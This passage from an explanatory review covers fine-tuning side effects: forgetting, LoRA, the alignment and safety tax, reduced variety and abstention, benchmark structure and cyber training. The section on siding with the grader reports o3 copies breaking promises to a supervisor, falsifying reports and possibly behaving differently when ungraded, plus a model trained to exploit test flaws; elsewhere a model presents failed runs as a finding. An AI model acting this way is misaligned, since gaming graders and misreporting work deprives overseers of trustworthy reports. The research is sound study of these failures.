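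Most of these models had 46 million weights or fewer. Only the Llama model, with about a billion, was near the size of the models people use. Marek and colleagues measured its forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Such tests often miss the damage that fine-tuning does to free-form answers, so the Llama result doesn't show that replay protects a model's ability to follow instructions.

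### Training a small set of added weights

Developers often fine-tune by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner tables to each original table $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \gamma A B.$$

Here $A$ has $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling number. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096-by-4,096 table trains 16.8 million weights. LoRA with a rank $r$ of 16 trains 131,000, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory but restricts what the model can learn, because the change to each table can combine only 16 patterns.

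Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics using full fine-tuning and LoRA. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model solved up to 49.7% of the problems on a programming test, compared with 41.7% for LoRA at rank 64 after four passes through the data. But full fine-tuning reduced the average score on three tests of common sense and science to 41.4%, while LoRA left it at 50.9%. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at programming and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better balance of learning and forgetting.

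Marek and colleagues found the opposite in a model with 205 million weights. After training on mathematical text, the LoRA version learned less and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues searched for the rate at which each method learned best.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) suggests that this choice explains much of the disagreement. In experiments with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, LoRA appeared to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning when the researchers considered only the best learning rate for the new task. When they also tried lower rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. A developer who looks only at the new-task score may still see less forgetting with LoRA, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate might work better.

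Other comparisons suggest that LoRA often forgets less because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the language model BERT learned several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lowered its scores on earlier tasks by an average of 19.9 points, and LoRA lowered them by 0.6. Yet the fully fine-tuned model had the higher average score at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the methods in Qwen2.5-1.5B when both had learned about the same amount. On a set of medical questions, full fine-tuning gained 191 correct answers and lost 264, while LoRA gained 193 and lost 286.

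LoRA may also prevent accidental improvements. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and measured nine other capabilities after each run. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose and 30 fell by at least 3 points, while the rest changed by less. Training with LoRA instead avoided 86% of the damage but kept only 5% of the improvements.

Even with equal learning, though, LoRA doesn't always forget less than other methods. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at the same new-task accuracy, but that some choices of learning rate and scaling made it forget more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with other methods that train few weights. LoRA forgot the least in nine of 12 settings, but in one of the exceptions,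 a LoRA run with a high learning rate forgot the most.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found a possible cause. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest patterns already in each table of weights. LoRA added what they call intruder dimensions, which are strong new patterns unlike any of the originals. When they weakened these patterns after training, the model got much better at predicting its pretraining text and hardly any worse at the new task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because weakening the suspected cause reduced the forgetting.

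### Whether larger models forget less

If a lack of capacity causes forgetting, larger models should forget less. Marek and colleagues found that they did, although replay made a bigger difference than size. Harmon and colleagues also found that larger models generally lost less, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off in models of three sizes. An earlier study by Luo and colleagues, summarized by Harmon and colleagues, found that forgetting got worse as models grew.

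These studies didn't all compare the same thing. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes until they had the same loss. A larger model reaches a given loss after less training, so in their experiment it also had more unused capacity. Released models rarely have the same loss. Larger ones usually start with higher scores, as they did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and so have more to lose. On a test with four options, a model that starts at 80% can fall by 55 points before it reaches chance (25%), but one that starts at 40% can fall by only 15. This alone could make larger models seem to forget more.

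Training settings can also hide an effect of model size, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too high for another. If a high learning rate causes the loss, extra capacity may not prevent it. Joshi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B also forgot badly at some settings and kept its capabilities at others, with similar gains. Since the same model could do both, a lack of capacity can't have caused the loss.

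### Whether a lost capability is still there

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue that fine-tuning often hides a capability rather than erasing it, by changing which task the model infers from a prompt. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), they restored lost capabilities by using a different prompt.

As an invented example, suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a model treats a prompt as a request for translation rather than for a medical answer. Fine-tuning on medicine multiplies the odds of a medical answer by 30 but doesn't change the model's ability to translate. The odds become 9 to 30, so the model now translates only 23% of the time. A more explicit prompt, which had odds of 999 to 1 before training, would still get a translation 97% of the time.

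*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* also describes work by Zheng and colleagues, who undid some forgetting by briefly training models on a few old examples. That suggests the knowledge had survived, since a few examples could hardly have retaught it from scratch. It's weaker evidence than recovering the knowledge with a prompt, because retraining changes the weights.

At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, such as programming and following instructions, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests where the model chooses between fixed options. The models may therefore have kept much of their knowledge while getting worse at producing a usable answer. But the two groups of tests also measure different capabilities, and writing a working program takes more than knowledge. Joshi and colleagues suggest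 testing the same capability in both forms.

Several groups have tried to repair models after fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir's method needs only the weights from before and after. For each table of weights, it keeps the strongest patterns in the change and undoes the rest, on the theory that the weaker patterns are mostly noise from thousands of training steps. In their 14 fine-tuned models, each with 3 or 4 billion weights, it reversed about 81% of the damage and kept 73% of the accidental improvements. Blending the old and new weights reversed 76% of the damage but kept only 56% of the improvements.

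The repaired models also kept 97% of their new-task scores, but they may have lost a larger share of the gain from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised a score from 70 to 80, keeping 97% of it would mean 77.6, a loss of almost a quarter of the gain. The method also puts back part of the original weights, so it can restore a capability that the fine-tuned model no longer had. Still, the results show that the new task did not require most of the damage.

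In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small side network to each fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. The side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, reads the model's internal activity and corrects it just before the output. A gate is meant to turn the correction off for requests in the model's specialist field. They trained side networks for nine specialized models, then trained another network to produce side networks for models outside its training set. On models from three new fields, the method brought the average general score to 93.4% of the original model's and kept 99.5% of the specialist score.

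A network that small probably couldn't hold programming and mathematics skills on its own, so the fine-tuned models must have kept much of theirs. But the side networks learned from general questions with correct answers, so they may have supplied some of the missing ability. Most of the general tests were also multiple choice, where fine-tuning tends to do less damage.

Whether a lost capability can be recovered may depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's outputs change quickly during fine-tuning, while its internal representations drift slowly as noise from the updates builds up. A capability that has disappeared from the outputs can still be recovered before the representations have drifted far.

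The training method also seems to affect the slower change. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. At about the same new-task accuracy, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. A capability that a model has merely stopped using should therefore be easier to recover after reinforcement learning, though the comparison did not test this.

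## The costs of safety training and of reasoning training

Developers also fine-tune models to change how they behave, for instance so that they refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call any capability lost in the process an alignment tax. The word "tax" reflects a worry that companies may skip safety training if it makes their models worse at coding or mathematics. Conversely, training a model to reason can make it more capable but less likely to refuse requests or to answer "I don't know".

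### The alignment tax in early assistants

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described the tax as a general concern and measured it for a very mild intervention, a prompt. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, placed before each request. On two tests of Python programming, it made small models clearly worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size, though the format of the questions mattered much more. None of these losses can have been forgetting, because a prompt does not change the weights.

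In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed GPT-3's weights, first by training it to imitate answers that people had written. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned GPT-3 more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than the original GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, one of common sense and one of French-to-English translation.

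To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed some pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The model was to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right].$$

The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over customers' requests $x$ and the answers $y$ that the current model $\pi$ writes, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model after the imitation stage. For example, if an answer's probability has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the logarithm is 0.69, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 takes 0.07 off the score. The last term rewards the model for still predicting passages $z$ from its pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. This is ordinary replay, which OpenAI could use because it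 had the original data.

Replay, which has the model practise on old text, reduced the losses on every test and raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. Increasing $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its old behaviour on customers' requests, worked less well. It lowered the reward a good deal and never fully restored reading comprehension, even when the penalty measured distance from GPT-3 itself.

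Human judges nevertheless preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The benchmarks and the judges measured different things. Public benchmarks mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Anthropic's researchers went further and argued that alignment training makes large models more capable. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether such training compromises capabilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no". The training made their small models much worse, but the models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better than their raw pretrained versions on nearly every test when given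 no worked examples. Models already trained on code also got better at programming. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training, a conclusion that would remove the worry about incentives.

However, the large models did no better than the raw ones when the prompt included worked examples. Examples show a raw model what kind of answer to give, so much of the bonus may have come from making existing abilities easier to use. That still helps users, who shouldn't have to write examples. The bonus also depends on what "alignment" includes. InstructGPT's training put helpfulness to the user first, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. Training a model to be more helpful should make it more useful, but this is little evidence of how much teaching it to refuse would degrade its other abilities.

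Bai and colleagues did study that conflict. A preference model scores answers as a reward model does, and one trained mainly to recognize helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognizing harmless ones, and vice versa. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some requests, since an assistant can't both explain how to rob a bank and refuse to. They don't conflict on most requests, and preference models trained on both kinds of data learned to tell the cases apart. Larger preference models did better on both and depended less on the exact mixture of data. The help that the developer wants the model to withhold is therefore the part of the tax that no recipe can remove.

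### The safety tax in reasoning models

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. They trained it for five passes through 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal paired every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain had long chains of thought. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer, according to an automatic judge.

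| Version of the model | Competition maths (AIME24) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

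DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the model's harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by 7.1 points. SafeChain's ten-point loss on the competition test amounts to three problems, since the test has only 30.

Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points each on the science test after training on DirectRefusal. SafeChain had more varied effects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with no reduction in harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

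Huang and colleagues' experiments don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, although they say it seems to be. They trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005, which also made Joshi and colleagues' Qwen model forget badly, so a gentler setting might have avoided much of the loss. DirectRefusal may also have taught the model to think briefly about everything, much as SmolLM3 learned to answer everything in one sentence. If so, some of the reasoning ability was still there, and making the model think for longer might have recovered it.

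Changing the training method seems to prevent most of the loss of reasoning ability. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also used a simple dataset of direct refusals, but trained only a small set of added weights. The models became as safe as with full training, and their reasoning ability stayed close to the original. Models trained with LoRA often forget less only because they learn less, but that can't explain this result if the safety gain was the same. Perhaps refusing is simple enough to need only a small change to the weights.

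Other remedies come from research on forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) constrains the direction of each safety update so that, to a first approximation, the loss on general material stays the same. In the earlier example with two weights, this meant removing the conflicting part of the new gradient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and got the best results by merging models, though a slight loss remained.

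The right length for the safety examples is less clear. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which shorter chains of thought gave a better balance of safety and reasoning, whereas Huang and colleagues' shortest examples did the most damage. But DirectRefusal also improved safety much more than SafeChain did, so their comparison doesn't show which length does less damage for the same gain in safety. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the DeepSeek model may have lost so little because a larger DeepSeek reasoning model had written the SafeChain answers. This would fit the finding that models forget less when they learn from answers like their own.

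Definitions of the tax can prejudge whether it is avoidable. The survey defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\; J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}}),$$

where $J$ is reasoning performance before and after safety training. A method that loses nothing then has a tax of zero. The method in *SAVeR$^2$* aims for this with a short stage of imitation, followed by reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples that a program can check.

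Developers can also try to give models better tendencies during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does this by adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Models still need safety training afterward, but it may have less to change.

The results from 2022 and 2025 conflict less than they seem to. Bai and colleagues compared their assistants with raw pretrained models, which had a lot to gain from learning how to answer a question. Huang and colleagues started with a model that already answered well and trained it only on harmful requests. Good alignment training can therefore make a model more useful overall, even if one badly designed stage makes it worse.

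### Less varied answers

A model can score better on every test and still lose variety. Ask a pretrained model for 16 stories from the same opening and they will differ a good deal, while an assistant's 16 stories tend to resemble one another. One measure of this converts each answer into a list of numbers $e$ that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between every pair of answers:

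$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right).$$

$K = 16$ answers make 120 pairs. $D$ is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied this measure to Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Across 15 tasks, $D$ averaged 0.32 for the pretrained model, 0.12 for the finished reasoning version (Think) and 0.11 for the finished version that answers directly (Instruct). The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

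| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced Instruct's variety much more than Think's. But Think had already lost most of its variety by imitating just two other models, so it had less left to lose. Instruct's supervised stage started from where Think's ended and restored some variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. Models that skipped both stages and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety.

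Some of the lost variety had no value because it came from wrong answers, which differ from one another in many ways and which training removes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again using only correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the decline in variety remained, but on one programming test only 38% did.

On school mathematics problems, the pretrained model got 56% right on a single attempt and the Think model got 93%. Given 16 attempts, every version solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. The training made the model far more reliable without adding much to the set of problems it could solve.

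The loss of variety is harder to dismiss for stories, because there are no wrong answers to remove. Another language model judged the finished models' stories better than the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but $D$ fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. That drop may hurt a writer looking for ideas, even though a reader who wants one story is better off. Variety also fell especially sharply on questions about contested values, by 78% in the Think model on one set. This matters if millions of people ask the same model such questions.

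To test whether reasoning first had made Think's answers less varied, Karouzos and colleagues made it answer directly. This didn't restore the variety, and accuracy fell. The narrowing is therefore in the weights, though a different prompt might still undo some of it. Further training can also undo some of it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were too uniform for their task and others too varied, and that fine-tuning on suitable examples moved both towards the right level. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend on the examples a developer chooses, and better answers don't have to be more alike.

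### Refusing and admitting ignorance after reasoning training

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the model's share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety training took place. The share also rose in the other two models, and models that had improved more at reasoning gave more harmful answers. With only three models, that last pattern could easily be chance.

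The models that lost refusals became less willing to refuse but kept the ability, since 1,000 examples were enough to make s1.1-32B refuse almost everything harmful. Safety training can instead weaken a model's reasoning without changing its willingness to answer. When Huang and colleagues asked for a particular Spanish swear word, the version trained on SafeChain still tried to supply it but failed to find the right one.

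Reasoning training also makes models less likely to answer "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting the facts from mathematics problems and leaving only the question. A model passes if it points out what is wrong with the question, expresses uncertainty or declines to answer.

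They compared s1.1-32B and a DeepSeek reasoning model with the model each was trained from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, where it was meant to improve performance. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting s1.1-32B think for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but did not improve, and sometimes worsened, its ability to recognize unanswerable ones.

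A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses $c$ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for "I don't know". If it has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays on average whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 3 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise suspect that rewards for correctness push models towards confident answers. They tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, and found that abstention fell after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The reasoning models in the main comparison learned by imitating worked solutions, so rewards can have affected them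 only indirectly. Solutions that always end in an answer may also teach models to answer rather than abstain.

Much of what these models lost was probably the habit of expressing doubt. Their chains of thought often mentioned uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models also register internally whether a problem can be solved, without stating it in their answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing the situations in which a model should not answer, abstention increased without many needless refusals. They doubt that such a prompt gives a model any deeper ability to reason about uncertainty. The increase still suggests that the loss comes from how the models were trained, since solving equations doesn't require a model to make up a dog's weight.

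### Reasoning well and following instructions

A user may want the right answer in a particular form, such as a proof in French of under 200 words. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), researchers trained Qwen models on mathematics by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved reasoning, but neither improved instruction following, and the researchers concluded that greater intelligence often comes "at the expense of obedience". Some other evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, imitation damaged instruction following but reinforcement learning did not.

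Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions without changing its weights. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on requests such as "mention AI three times" and found that reasoning first could make them less likely to comply. If a model complies when it answers directly, it still has the ability to follow the instruction. One proposed remedy is to use a separate program to decide whether a request needs reasoning.

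Models have more trouble following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models would follow instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Even the best model complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance fell further on difficult problems. This figure includes no comparison with the same models before reasoning training, so it doesn't show whether that training made them worse at following instructions. Developers may never have trained them to follow instructions about their reasoning.

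### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually a program that scores the model's answers. A model could learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, numbering in the thousands. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two.

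They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its programming task only by using it. An early copy broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

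The late copy kept its promise mainly when it had learned that the grader wanted it to. It was evidently able to keep the promise, so this too is a matter of willingness, not ability.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later copies sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. If later copies had just been better at absorbing documents of any kind, all these preferences should have grown stronger. The trend was clear on some tests but weaker and mixed on two of the four that the researchers examined most closely, and they don't know why.

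Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For a weaker cheater based on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

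Better training recipes may or may not avoid this side effect. A developer can add refusals to the training data or reward a model for admitting ignorance, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn those rewards too. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could also do well on safety tests for the same reason, then behave differently when it isn't being graded. The copies of o3 they tested had no safety training, so the rates of broken promises don't apply to the version OpenAI released.

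## Released models, including models given no cyber training

Released models are weaker evidence about causes than fine-tuning experiments, which compare one model before and after a known change. Between releases, a company changes many things at once and discloses few of them. But released models do show what happens when developers try to improve almost everything. Most scores have risen together. If gains usually brought losses, each new model would do better on some tests and worse on others.

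### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have scores on every benchmark, and a benchmark that was hard for the models of 2023 may be far too easy for those of 2026, so a simple average wouldn't work. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach.

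Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

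A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B help to place all three benchmarks on the same scale. Scores close to 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is, so Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

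The formula uses only one capability number for each model. A model that was excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else would get a middling score, and the index would not show that it was unusual. The index is therefore useful for tracking trade-offs only if one number predicts a model's separate scores well.

### How much one factor explains

A released model's ranking on one benchmark predicts its ranking on others fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

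Several groups have looked for a general factor in these scores, as psychologists do with people's test results, and measured how much of the variation between models it explains. The highest estimate is 90%, from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which compared 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. It gives the usual range for people as 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, although up to two smaller factors were also larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the largest component explained about half of the variation in its data.

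The choice of tests and models accounts for some of this spread. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested 12 models on 50 strategy games, and the first factor explained only 38% of the variation. Even that figure overstates the factor, because with so few models some games will correlate by chance. In simulated data with no common factor, the largest factor explained 33% or less of the variation in 95% of cases. The games therefore seem to share something, but much less than ordinary benchmarks do.

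Earlier studies also disagreed about whether one factor was enough. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributed 65.6% of the variation on 12 tests to a general factor, but a statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. Two skills can be nearly uncorrelated even when there is a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

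None of these figures rules out trade-offs, because differences in total ability can hide them among models, as they can among people. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. In the formula used earlier for verbal and spatial ability, if half the total has a variance of 100 across several years of models, and the way models divide the total has a variance of 4, the correlation is $96/104 = 0.92$. Among models released in the same month, half the total might have a variance of only 4. If the variance in how models divide it were still 4, the correlation would be zero, even though the trade-off would be just as strict.

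### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. The abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers can afford to do all the work.

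In the contingent world, a developer could withhold a capability by not working on it, but in the deep world that capability would improve along with everything else.

What remains in the scores after removing the general component provides some evidence for the contingent world. Models scored high on the next-largest component if they were good at office work and operating a computer, and low if they were good at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other multi-step tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

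This component was barely larger than expected from random data, and Epoch treats it as only weak evidence. It also doesn't show that work on programming made Claude worse at mathematics. Anthropic may just have put less effort into mathematics, which would be a tradeoff in how it used its resources rather than between the model's abilities.

### Equal scores, different strengths

The strongest models of late 2026 also differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On Epoch's separate indexes for particular subjects, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

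The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied at the top of the index in November 2026. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

These scores are the percentage of items on a grading list that a model's work satisfies, and Epoch would hand a task over only to a model that scored 100%. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an earlier round in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs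 returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so models can tie on an index of benchmarks and still differ on open-ended work. But the 17-point gap may be imprecise. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, so two tasks that one model did perfectly and the other failed completely could produce a gap that large.

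A separate test supports the idea that the profiles differ. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. Software engineering was also GPT-6 Astra's weaker subject on Epoch's indexes.

These comparisons are between different companies' models, so they can't show a trade-off. GPT-6.2 Astra may trail Claude at software engineering and still be better at it than every earlier OpenAI model. A model whose developer deliberately neglected one capability would help show whether that capability can stay behind while the others advance.

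### What happened when Anthropic left out cyber training

A model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them, but also to attackers. Anthropic therefore kept Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time, from general release, and put new safeguards on a less capable one, Claude Opus 4.7. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. The announcement gave no details of the method and no measurement of its effect. Opus 4.7 was worse than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also less capable in general, so that difference doesn't show that the efforts worked.

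There is much more evidence about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. In its *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanied the release, Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It attributes the model's cyber skills to general improvements. It also compares the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a stronger model it had withheld from general release.

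The tests measure two skills, finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working demonstration that someone could use the flaw to take control of the software.

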